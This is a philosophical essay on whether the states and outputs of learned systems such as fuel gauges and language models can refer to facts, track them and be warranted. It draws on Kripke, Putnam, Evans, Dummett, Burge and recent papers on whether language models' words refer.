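# Reference without warrant in learned systems

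## What does it mean to refer to a fact, to track it and to vouch for it?

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Familiar examples are image classifiers, which label pictures, and language models, which produce text. Such a system can be right about the world most of the time and still be unable to justify a given answer, identify its wrong answers, or show that anybody should rely on it. "Reference without warrant" means that a state or output of the system is about something and reliably matches it, but the system can offer nothing to support the match. Questions about what a state or output refers to belong to the philosophy of language and mind, and questions about its support belong to epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

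A car's fuel gauge shows most of the same features, and it is simple enough to take apart.

### What the needle is about

A car's fuel gauge uses a float on an arm inside the tank. When the arm moves, it changes the resistance of an electrical part, which moves a needle on the dashboard, as The Drive's *What Is a Fuel Gauge* explains. When the needle is at the halfway mark, the gauge represents the tank as half full. A representation is a state or output that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Its content is what it represents as being the case, here that the tank is half full. That content is true if the tank is in fact half full.

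Truth depends on both content and the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Its truth depends on the weather and on its being a belief about sunshine. If it had been a belief that today is hot, the same weather might have made it false.

Many things vary with other things without representing them. Puddles vary with rainfall, but a puddle can't be wrong about how much rain fell. Many philosophers distinguish real representations by their capacity for error, and they usually explain how error is possible by appealing to function. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when damage stops it from doing so, and a gauge can have the function of showing the fuel level even when it fails to. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, allow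 that designers' intentions may give some artificial systems this kind of function. That seems enough for the gauge, since engineers built it to show the fuel level. It is much harder to say where the states of a trained network could get a function from.

Reference is the relation between a word or state and the thing in the world that it is about. A fuel gauge's needle refers to the fuel in its own tank. A word can refer to a thing without stating a fact about it. The name "Paris" refers to a city and is neither true nor false. "Paris is the capital of France" states a fact about the city, while "Paris is the capital of Spain" refers to the same city but is false. Likewise, if the needle stands at half when the tank is a quarter full, it still refers to the fuel in that tank, but it can't refer to the fact that the tank is half full, because there is no such fact. Strictly, a system refers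 to things and represents them as being some way, and "referring to a fact" is shorthand for doing that truly.

The same gap exists in perception. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, distinguishes seeing a duck from seeing that it is a duck. Someone who looks at a distant, barely visible duck in dim light sees it and gets information about it, but may have no idea what it is.

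### Right by luck, reliably right, and entitled

Suppose the fuel gauge's needle has jammed at the halfway mark and the tank is empty. The reading is still about the fuel in that tank, which is why a driver who trusts it can end up stranded. If the owner then fills the tank halfway, the reading becomes true even though the gauge is still broken.

The jammed gauge lacks tracking. A state tracks a fact when it varies reliably with that fact, so that the state would usually differ if the fact did. A run of correct readings doesn't establish tracking, because tracking depends on what would happen in other circumstances. Dretske gives the example of a thermometer that reads 72°F in his room while another person's room also happens to be at 72°F. The thermometer carries information only about his room, because a lower temperature there would have changed the reading, while a lower temperature in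 the other room would not.

Dretske turned this into an exact definition, and a strict one. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. He applies it to a gas gauge: the reading carries the information that there is gas left only if, given that reading, the probability that there is gas left is 1. A threshold of 0.9 might look more sensible, but Dretske thinks that it breaks down when signals pass along a chain. If one signal makes a second 0.91 probable, and the second makes some fact 0.91 probable, the first may make the fact only about 0.83 probable (0.91 × 0.91, if any failure along the way spoils the result). The information would vanish between the two ends although every link had passed it on. He also points to a bag with 94 red balls and 6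 white ones. Nobody who draws a ball unseen knows, just from the mixture, that it is red.

A probability of 1 seems unattainable, since springs weaken and people play pranks. Dretske replies that anyone who measures a flow of information has to hold some circumstances fixed. He calls these the channel conditions and sets the probability of their changing at zero. He admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic, and thinks the same is true of our ordinary talk of knowledge. Trained systems make mistakes even in normal conditions, so the looser standard, "would usually differ", suits them better.

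Tracking does not guarantee truth either. If a fuel gauge's needle always sits a quarter of the dial too high, it moves with the fuel level but every reading is wrong. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, holds that human experience could be like this. There may be no colours, in which case our colour experiences reliably misrepresent objects. Theories that explain representation by tracking have trouble allowing for such a case, which she considers a serious objection to them.

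In real fuel gauges, the float responds to the depth of the fuel, not its volume, so a float at the rear of the tank gives too high a reading when the car is going uphill (LeeH 2015, *Gas-gauge Inaccuracies*). And according to NIST, the US standards institute, a manufacturer may set "Full" at a level just below the tank's actual capacity. Measuring the tank can't settle whether a needle on "Full" is then slightly wrong or whether "Full" just means the level the manufacturer chose, because that is a question about content.

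Warrant is what entitles a believer or speaker to a claim. Many philosophers call it justification, and Long, in *Epistemic Justification*, traces the subject to Socrates' question in Plato's *Meno* about what must be added to true belief to make it knowledge. The gauge presumably has no beliefs, so it is easier to ask whether the driver's beliefs are warranted. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, retells a case from Jonathan Vogel in which Roxanne forms her beliefs about her tank by reading the gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it, and she has no justification for believing that it is reliable or that it is not. Her beliefs track the fuel level, but philosophers dispute whether that alone entitles her to them. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable.

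Conversely, a driver whose mechanic tested the gauge yesterday has good reasons to trust it this morning, even if a wire came loose overnight and the needle no longer tracks anything.

### Three ways to vouch for a claim

Warrant is a property of a claim or a believer, while certifying is an act. A believer could conceivably have a warrant and be unable to produce it on demand. "Certify" also covers three different achievements that are easy to confuse.

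Part of vouching for a claim is giving reasons for it. If you ask a driver why she thinks the tank is half full, she may answer that she filled it on Sunday and has driven two hundred miles since. Those reasons bear on the claim, and someone else can examine them. An engineer can explain how floats and resistors move the needle on the fuel gauge, but the gauge itself has no reasons to give for its reading.

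A system could also vouch for its claims by distinguishing the true ones from the false ones. A fuel gauge that is right in 95 readings out of 100 is reliable, but it cannot do this at all if the five wrong readings look just like the rest. Suppose an engineer adds a tilt sensor that lights a lamp on steep hills, where the float misreads. The lamp then flags some of the wrong readings, even though it gives no reason to believe anything about the fuel.

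Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, is related to this ability but weaker. If the gauge displayed "95% sure" next to every reading, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find the five errors.

A source may also have to establish its own reliability, which concerns the source as a whole rather than any single reading. A car's owner can do this for a fuel gauge by running the tank dry, adding fuel ten litres at a time from a metered pump, and noting where the needle stops. This test relies on the pump, whereas a test that relied only on the gauge would be circular. Vogel invented the case of Roxanne to raise this problem of circularity.

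A system can succeed at one kind of certification and fail at the others. The lamp picks out bad readings without giving reasons. The pump test can show that a gauge is accurate to within a few litres without showing its owner which of next week's readings will be off. People who readily give reasons for their beliefs often do so for false ones too. Whether a system can certify what it represents is therefore three questions: whether it can pick out its errors, whether it can be shown to be accurate overall, and whether it can give reasons. The answers may differ for a given system. It also matters who does the certifying. The owner, the mechanic and the pump can all vouch for a gauge from outside, which is different from the gauge vouching for itself.

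### Two kinds of externalism

Philosophers use "externalism" for two separate doctrines, and the debate over reference without warrant is hard to follow for anyone who confuses them.

Semantic externalism holds that what words and states refer to depends at least partly on factors outside the speaker or system. For words, externalists cite factors such as the history of a name's use. Two identical fuel gauges in different cars can both read half, and the wiring determines which tank each one is about, not anything inside the gauge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* describes the corresponding view of minds, that a thinker must stand in the right relation to an environment to have certain beliefs. Opponents hold that having those beliefs depends only on the thinker's intrinsic properties.

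Internalists and externalists about justification disagree about what entitles somebody to a belief. Two drivers might have exactly the same inner lives, while one has a working gauge and the other has a gauge that jammed an hour ago and happens to show the same reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists hold that inner duplicates are justified in believing the same things, so the two drivers are equally justified. An externalist denies this general principle, and may say that the working gauge gives its driver a justification that the other driver lacks.

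Internalists disagree about what "inner" covers. Some mean whatever a thinker can discover by reflection, and others mean the thinker's whole mental life, including any parts that reflection can't reach. Philosophers of mind draw the line differently. They may count the acidity of a person's blood as internal because it is inside the body, whereas epistemologists may count it as external because nobody can discover it by reflection.

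On the face of it, neither externalism entails the other. A philosopher could hold that "fuel" refers to what it does because of the speaker's surroundings, and also that the speaker is entitled to beliefs about fuel only on grounds she can reach by reflection. The reverse combination looks coherent too. But philosophers dispute whether the doctrines are independent, and Carter, Kallestrup and colleagues, in *Varieties of Externalism*, treat their compatibility as a question to investigate. The worry concerns self-knowledge. If the content of a thought depends on surroundings the thinker has not examined, reflection may fail to reveal exactly what she is thinking, and then it is unclear how reflection could reveal what justifies it.

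*On the compatibility of epistemic internalism and content externalism* argues that internalism about justification is largely unaffected by which theory of content is right, because it depends on how things are from the subject's point of view. *A new argument for the incompatibility of content externalism with justification internalism* (2021) calls two existing arguments for a conflict implausible as they stand, but revises one into a version it describes as promising. If the revised argument works, anyone who accepts content externalism must also accept externalism about justification, even though the first is a view about what determines the content of a thought and the second is about what justifies a belief.

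### From gauges to trained networks

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. An activation is the number a unit produces for a particular input, and a network's activations are all of these numbers together. Engineers train the network rather than setting its weights by hand. They choose a loss function, which measures how badly the network performs a task, and run an algorithm that slightly adjusts the weights after each example to reduce the loss. For an image classifier, the task might be to label each photograph in a large set correctly.

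Language models are networks trained to predict text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens before it, written P(token i | token 1, …, token i−1). In Millière and Buckner's example, "be" might get the highest probability after "To be or not to". To produce a passage, the program picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Pretraining on an enormous body of writing, often trillions of words, yields a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining then adjusts the weights using sample conversations and human rankings that favour helpful and honest answers.

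A language model differs from the gauge in two ways that matter here. The people who printed the gauge's dial decided what each needle position stands for, but nobody has labeled the model's activations in this way. Researchers have to look for patterns that stand for something, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. The second difference is that a gauge produces only its reading, while a language model will also give any user who asks a paragraph of reasons for its answer and a figure for its confidence. It generates these token by token, just as it generated the answer. They have the form of vouching, but it takes experiments to find out how far they bear on whether the answer is right.

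## Can words refer when their user knows almost nothing about what they name?

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers usually said that a speaker's knowledge connects a name like "Aristotle" to the person it names. According to descriptivism, a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Gottlob Frege let different speakers attach different descriptions to one name, provided the descriptions all fit the same thing. One speaker may know Aristotle as Alexander's teacher, and another may know him only as the author of a book on a syllabus. John Searle loosened the view further, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* explains. He took a name's meaning to be roughly a weighted list of such descriptions joined by "or", so a speaker can get some of them wrong and still refer to Aristotle.

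If descriptivism were right, referring to a thing would require a fair number of true beliefs about it, so a system with none couldn't even say something false about it.

### Ignorance, error and the chain of communication

Saul Kripke argued against descriptivism in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, partly by pointing out how little speakers may know about what they name. Many people know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, and they don't assume he was the only one. That description fits many men, so descriptivism predicts that "Cicero" refers to nobody when these people use it. But if one of them says that Cicero was born in Athens, she is wrong about Cicero, so her use of the name does refer to him.

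Other cases involve mistaken beliefs. Most people who have heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano credit him with discovering the axioms of arithmetic named after him, but Richard Dedekind found them earlier. If "Peano" refers to whoever fits that description, these people are talking about Dedekind, and what they say about the axioms is true. Kripke thought they were clearly talking about Peano and were wrong about him.

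Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use a variant in which the speaker knows even less. Luke, a logic student, has never heard of Peano until he reads a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke then texts the claim to a friend. His only substantial description of Peano is "the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which fits only Gödel. Descriptivism therefore predicts that Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel and that his message is true. But the message is false because Peano didn't prove the result. So Luke has referred to Peano, even though his description fits Gödel and he couldn't have told the two men apart.

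On Kripke's picture, a chain of communication connects Luke's word to Peano. Somebody gives a person a name, in what Kripke calls a baptism. Other people pick the name up and pass it on, and eventually it reaches Luke through an article. Each person who picks it up must intend to use it for whatever the previous person used it for. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't have this intention, so they start a new chain. Beliefs about the person can get lost or garbled at every link without changing whom the name refers to.

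Descriptivists can reply that Luke does have some true beliefs about Peano, for instance that people call him "Peano". But Kripke showed that reference doesn't require every belief of this kind to be true. Suppose that Peano's contemporaries all called him "Georg Kreisel" and later writers introduced the name "Peano". Luke would still refer to him, even if he wrongly assumed that Peano's friends used the name. A more careful descriptivist can give Luke the description "the person at the start of the chain that brought this name to me". This description picks out the right person, as expected, since it comes from Kripke's own picture. But it wouldn't help Luke recognise Peano in a photograph or sort true claims about him from false ones. Even if this version of descriptivism is correct, Luke can refer to Peano without knowing who he was in any useful sense.

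These arguments all rely on judgments about what speakers in odd situations have said, which not everyone shares. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery, Mallon, Nichols and colleagues gave versions of Kripke's cases to students in the United States and Hong Kong, and the American students gave Kripke's answer more often. This weakens the arguments somewhat, though the Hong Kong students weren't unanimous either.

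### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

Luke's belief about Peano was false, but Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975) describes a case in which speakers' beliefs don't settle what they refer to, even though no false belief is to blame. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. Its inhabitants speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water". Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on both planets associated the same descriptions with "water" and drew the same inferences from it. Yet the Earth word referred to H2O and the Twin Earth word referred to XYZ. A traveller from Earth who pointed at a lake on Twin Earth and said "That's water" would be wrong.

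The speakers' beliefs are the same, so they can't explain this difference. Putnam's explanation is that the two communities have used the word around different liquids. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the objection that "water" changed its meaning when chemists discovered its composition. They reply that the chemists made a discovery about water, which they could hardly have done if they had just given the word a new meaning.

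Putnam also considered people who can't tell an elm from a beech. They may have exactly the same beliefs about both, such as that each is a large deciduous tree. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", her statement is false, so her word "beech" refers to beeches. This is again partly because of the word's history, and partly because she defers to experts, using "beech" for whatever tree they use it for. Putnam called this reliance on experts the division of linguistic labour.

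The cases support the conclusion that a speaker can refer to something without knowing anything that would distinguish it from everything else. They also show that Luke's reference to Peano doesn't depend on his justification for believing the claim. If he had typed the sentence as a wild guess, it would still have been about Peano. The cases don't show that he lacks warrant, because he read the claim in an article, and many philosophers would say that this gave him some justification for believing it. Speakers who know this little still depend on other people who know more, such as someone who once met Peano or someone who can tell beeches from elms.

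### Evans on Madagascar and on thought

Gareth Evans accepted that causal history matters, but he argued in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) that Kripke's chain isn't enough to determine what a name refers to. He cited a story from an older book on place names, in which "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors, misunderstood them, and applied it to the island. He presumably intended to use the name as they did, so he met Kripke's condition. The chain from modern speakers leads back through him to the mainland, but "Madagascar" now refers to the island.

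Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information its users associate with it. Almost everything people now believe about Madagascar comes from dealings with the island, so the name refers to the island. Unlike descriptivism, this account allows the information to be false, as long as it came from the thing named. Kripke replied in a later addition to his lectures that present speakers' settled intention to refer to the island overrides the name's link to what it originally named. On both accounts, a name's history alone doesn't fix its reference, because the way people use the name can change what it refers to.

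In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans set a stricter requirement for thoughts. He defended a principle, which he traced to Bertrand Russell, that to think about a particular thing, one must know which thing it is. This requires being able to distinguish it from all other things. Evans imagined someone who once saw two indistinguishable steel balls circling each other and now remembers nothing about one that he doesn't also remember about the other. It seems odd to say that this person could be thinking about just one of them.

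Evans nevertheless allowed that people who can't identify a name's bearer may use the name to refer, because they rely on others who can. He called the people who know the bearer "producers" and those who rely on them "consumers". Luke is a consumer, so on this view his message is about Peano, but it is doubtful whether he has a thought about Peano in the full sense. Someone could therefore accept all the conclusions of the Peano case about words but reject them about minds.

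### Dummett on meaning and warrant

Michael Dummett doubted that anyone could explain meaning without bringing in warrant. In *What Is a Theory of Meaning? (II)* (1976), he started from the premise that people learn a language from what others say and when they say it, and show that they understand a sentence by how they use it. If understanding a sentence consisted in knowing what would make it true, even where nobody could ever find out whether it was, then nothing a speaker did could show that she had this knowledge. Dummett concluded that a theory of meaning should explain a sentence by the conditions in which speakers can recognise that they are entitled to assert it.

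In an earlier paper Dummett discussed the statement that Jones was brave, where Jones is dead and never faced any danger. He saw no ground for insisting that the statement must be true or false if nothing anyone could find out would count for or against it. On this approach a name gets its meaning by helping to fix when speakers may assert the sentences it occurs in, so one can't settle what "Peano" refers to before considering warrant. Robert Brandom's account of content, which starts from what speakers may infer from a claim, also conflicts with that order.

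I think whether this rules out reference without warrant depends on whose warrant is at issue. Dummett agreed that a speaker's use of words is judged by the practice of the whole community, which includes historians who know how to check a claim about Peano. Luke can therefore take part in the practice without being able to check anything himself. But Dummett's view does seem to exclude a practice in which nobody could ever certify anything. His opponents would reject even that restriction. They say that people can understand "Jones was brave" when they can't check it, because they know "Jones" and "brave" from other sentences that they can check.

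### Can a speaker know what her own words refer to?

A standard example of how semantic externalism might threaten self-knowledge is called slow switching. Suppose that someone moves from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing and lives there for decades. For the first few days, her word "water" presumably still refers to H2O. After years of drinking XYZ and talking with the locals about it, her word seems to refer to XYZ, though nothing ever feels different to her. She apparently can't tell, just by reflecting, which liquid her thoughts are about. This is puzzling because people normally take themselves to know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings.

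Tyler Burge argued in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988) that a person can know what she is thinking without first ruling out that she is on Twin Earth, just as someone who sees a tree can know that it is a tree without first ruling out clever fakes. To judge "I am thinking that water is wet", she has to think that water is wet, and her judgment uses the same concept as that thought. If her surroundings have made the concept refer to XYZ, the water-like liquid on Twin Earth, then it refers to XYZ in both the thought and the judgment, so the judgment is true wherever she is.

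Paul Boghossian thought this made self-knowledge too easy. In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), he imagined telling the traveller about the switches and then asking what she was thinking about on some past day. She can't say, and since she hasn't forgotten anything, he argued, she can't have known it on the day either. Burge later replied that memory can preserve the content of an old thought without the thinker having to identify it again.

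Burge seems right that the thinker can't be mistaken about her present thought in the way the puzzle suggests. But his reply gives her no way to tell a thought about H2O from a thought about the other liquid. She can state the content of her thought correctly and still fail a test in which she must choose between the two liquids. Knowing what one refers to, in Burge's sense, therefore requires much less than being able to pick it out.

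### Brains in vats and a machine that talks about apples

Every speaker so far has had some causal link, direct or borrowed, to what she refers to. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined a case without that link. All thinking creatures are, and always have been, brains in a vat, and a computer feeds them the experiences of an ordinary life. The apparatus came about by chance. When one of these brains thinks the words "There is a tree", it has never had contact with a tree, and neither has anyone it could have borrowed the word from. Putnam held that its word "tree" doesn't refer to trees. It might refer to trees in the simulated images, or to whatever in the computer's program produces those images.

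He drew a surprising conclusion from this:

1. If we had always been brains in a vat, our word "vat" would not refer to real vats.
2. Our sentence "We are brains in a vat" would then mean something about images or programs, and it would be false, because we wouldn't be brains in a vat in the image.
3. If we are not brains in a vat, the sentence is false in its ordinary sense.
4. So the sentence is false in either case.

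The argument doesn't apply to someone whose brain was put in a vat recently, since her words would keep their old reference for a while. It also assumes that a thinker knows her word "vat" refers to vats, which brings back the worry about slow switching. Philosophers still disagree about whether it refutes scepticism. For a theory of reference, the important step is the first one, that an inner life identical to ours isn't enough for reference to trees if nothing connects it to trees.

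In the same chapter, Putnam discussed a machine that converses well but has no senses or limbs. Its programmers had seen apples, so the machine's talk about apples was causally connected to them. Putnam thought this connection was far too weak, because the machine would go on talking about apples as before even if they all disappeared. He concluded that it didn't refer to apples at all.

That objection requires something like tracking, which is too strong a requirement in other cases. Luke's use of "Peano" doesn't respond to Peano's present condition either, and people continued to write about Peano in the same way after he died. Putnam could answer that Luke has contact with plenty of other things. Even so, his example of the machine shows that Putnam, one of the founders of externalism about reference, didn't think it extended to a system with only text. Recent philosophers have used his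 cases to argue that it does.

### Mandelkern and Linzen's argument

Sceptics about language models often argue that a model trained only on text receives strings of symbols, and that the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for. The model has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges. They conclude that its word "apple" no more refers to apples than does a trail of ants that happens to spell "apple" in the sand.

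Mandelkern and Linzen answer in steps:

1. The ants' trail and Luke's text message may have the same shape, but only Luke's message says something about Peano.
2. Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, since his one substantial belief about Peano is false and he has never had any experience of the man.
3. The explanation is that Luke's word belongs to a history of use that leads back to Peano, while the ants' trail has no such history.
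4. Language models don't receive bare shapes. They receive words that people wrote, and those words have histories of the same kind.
5. So if a model's use of "Peano" continues that history in the right way, its word refers to Peano, whatever the model lacks in beliefs and experience.

The argument removes one reason for scepticism, but it doesn't establish that the words refer, because its last step is conditional and Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument for the condition. Their evidence is that models seem to use language in ordinary ways, which makes them more like Luke than the ants. They ask only whether the model's words refer, which is a separate question from whether the model itself refers to anything, as a speaker does.

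A thought experiment supports the argument that text alone can be enough for reference. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages from his brain, which he gradually learns to use well. If he writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, most people would presumably say that he has referred to Peano. The example is a good answer to the claim that text can never be enough. But Izzy is also a human being with needs and wishes, and a message such as "Get me out of here!" clearly expresses something he wants. A critic who thinks that reference requires intentions can therefore accept that Izzy refers but deny that a language model does.

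Kripke's account requires an intention, as the aardvark shows. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a demanding version of this requirement from a lighter one. Under the demanding version, a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her main beliefs. This version fails because it implies that Luke refers to Gödel. Under the lighter version, she must only intend, perhaps without ever putting it into words, to use the name as her community does. Children meet this lighter requirement, ants don't, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do.

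In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that language models have no mental states but argues that training fills the role that the intention plays in people. He argues that the intention only keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and that training builds a model to use words as they are used in its training texts. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this reliance on the causal theory needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses texts only as data about which words follow which, as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the books say.

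I think this objection is weaker than it looks. Counting "and" ignores nearly everything about how the books use the word, but a model can't predict the next word well without distinguishing "Peano" from "Gödel" in thousands of contexts. Koch's proposal requires the model to preserve a pattern of use, which training does. It is still an open question whether preserving a pattern amounts to continuing a practice.

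### History contains too much

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag disputes an earlier step, the claim that a word's history explains its reference. History can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since people on Earth used the word around H2O and never around XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. H2O contains oxygen, so wherever people used the word around H2O, they also used it around oxygen.

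His point relies on the principle that to explain why one thing happened instead of another, we have to cite a difference between them. Suppose that John develops paresis, a complication of untreated syphilis, and his friends José and Maryan don't. John's syphilis explains the contrast only if his friends didn't have it too. H2O and oxygen are both part of the history of "water", so being part of that history can't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen.

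Deference to chemists might supply the difference, but only if the speaker defers to the right set of their uses. Ostertag considers the idea that chemists, at least in scientific exchanges, use "water" only for pure H2O. But a chemist who asks for a warm water bath accepts an ordinary mixture of isotopes, which she would not do in an isotope-sensitive experiment. It is hard to see how a speaker could defer to the right uses without the beliefs and abilities that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

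I think this is a sound objection to the claim that history is sufficient. But it applies to people as much as to models, and people do refer to water. English speakers in 1700 had no concept of oxygen. Their word "water" presumably referred to the liquid and not to one of its components because they treated it as the name of something they could drink, pour and wash in. Language models use the word in the same way in their text. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference might require drawing suitable inferences, and point out that these models are good at connections between words. It is unclear whether inferences learned from text can narrow a word's reference in this way. Ostertag himself accepts that models' words could refer if models can have referential intentions or if reference doesn't need deference.

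### Do words refer, or only people?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for proper names and words for natural kinds but object to extending it to words in general. It isn't obvious what the history of the word "democracy" leads back to. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when someone is speaking, and a language model has no clear location. "Us" and "them" depend on whom the speaker has in mind.

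Their more basic complaint is also about words themselves. In their view, a word is an instruction to the mind of someone who understands it, and people use words to refer to things, but the words themselves do not refer. A reader sees exactly the same marks in the ants' trail and Luke's message, but takes different things to lie behind them. They therefore think a model's output is true or false only in relation to the judgments of the people who read it.

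Baggio and Murphy recognize a problem with this position. If "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only on some reader's interpretation, then fact-checking a model's biography of Peano becomes a dispute over interpretations. They suggest treating the character a chatbot plays, instead of the model itself, as the member of the linguistic community, at least for purposes such as checking a summary of research. The restriction to names and kind words seems right to me, and it has little effect on Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, since these are the words they discuss. The claim that only people refer is harder to assess, because Mandelkern and Linzen deliberately address a question other than whether the model refers.

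Another objection is that language models work with tokens, which don't always coincide with anything that has a history of referring. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), have a good answer. A photocopier responds to patches of ink, not to words, but a photocopied page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. Reference depends on whether the process reliably preserves the words, whatever units it works with.

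### The argument that the output has no meaning

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) defends the most sweeping conclusion. It argues that words have literal meaning on an occasion only if their producer has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat" even though the context favoured the other reading. They think the point applies beyond ambiguous words, because any string of marks could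 belong to countless possible languages, and something about the speaker must settle which one she is using.

On their account, Sita needs only to have two separate concepts, one for the animal and one for the equipment, and to have been led to speak by the animal concept. She doesn't need to reflect on language. For the second premise, they argue that a language model has nothing comparable. A tokeniser gives "bat" the same code in both uses, training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and the same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans. They say that nothing in the model represents its codes as words.

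The claim about ambiguity doesn't fit what researchers have found. The code for "bat" is the same for both senses only when the text enters the network, and later layers combine it with the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, in which Coenen and colleagues found that the internal vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. So a model can have internal states that distinguish the animal from the equipment and affect what it writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a cluster isn't yet a concept of a mammal. That depends on whether internal states represent things, which is a separate question from whether words do. When a model writes an ambiguous sentence with no context, there may well be no fact about which reading is correct.

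One view explains the appearance of meaning by pretence. Readers treat the output as if a competent speaker had written it and give it what proponents call ersatz meaning. They can still acquire knowledge from the output, even though on this view the chatbot hasn't told them anything. For example, if someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that bats can, the reader picks the sensible interpretation and may learn something true.

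### Borrowed meaning and new names

Lederman and Mahowald try to explain how a model's output could have meaning without assuming that the model has intentions. A copy inherits its meaning from the original, even if nobody meant to make the copy and a loose page just blew into a broken photocopier. This account is harder to apply to whole sentences than to single words. If a program picked words at random from a library, each "Shakespeare" it printed could inherit its reference from a page in the library. But if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be an accident, like letters the wind had blown into the sand.

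They think that modern language models avoid this problem because their output also depends on whether their training text is intelligible. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, but it would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. Its new sentences therefore take their structure, as well as their words, from the training text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language that has the same sentences and statistics as English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on it would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that the model isn't sensitive to intelligibility. But the example doesn't seem to test that, because changing what the sentences mean doesn't make them unintelligible. Speakers of the other language would understand them. An externalist would also expect the two models to be identical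 inside but differ in reference, like the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth.

Newly coined names are a more serious problem, which Lederman and Mahowald raise against their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for the person and state some facts. It came up with "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety, grew increasingly paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But nobody in the training data had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so GPT-4 had no existing reference to borrow. They describe an even purer case in which a model draws a new picture out of text characters and names its parts, which nobody could have named earlier because they did not exist.

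Human intentions could enter at several points, and Lederman and Mahowald find difficulties with each of them:

- Human feedback during posttraining might align the model's words with human purposes. But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and probably could coin names too.
- The user who wrote the prompt might intend the new name to refer to the person described. But a random process could by luck produce the same prompt, and the answer would seem to refer just as well.
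- A reader might give the name its reference. But then a frog whose croak sounded like "rain", and which croaked only before wet days, would be speaking English.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model might have intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't need consciousness or any particular inner mechanism. If a model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, Kripke's account of how people introduce names would apply without change. Lederman and Mahowald treat the new names as some evidence for this view, but acknowledge that one could instead deny that such names refer.

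I'm less sure than they are that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died with him. The description suggests Robespierre, mainly because of the paranoia, but it doesn't single him out beyond doubt. A human author could settle the matter by saying whom she had in mind. If somebody later asks a model whom it meant, its answer might report an earlier choice or might just be the most plausible continuation of the text. The picture is the better example because the named parts are on the page.

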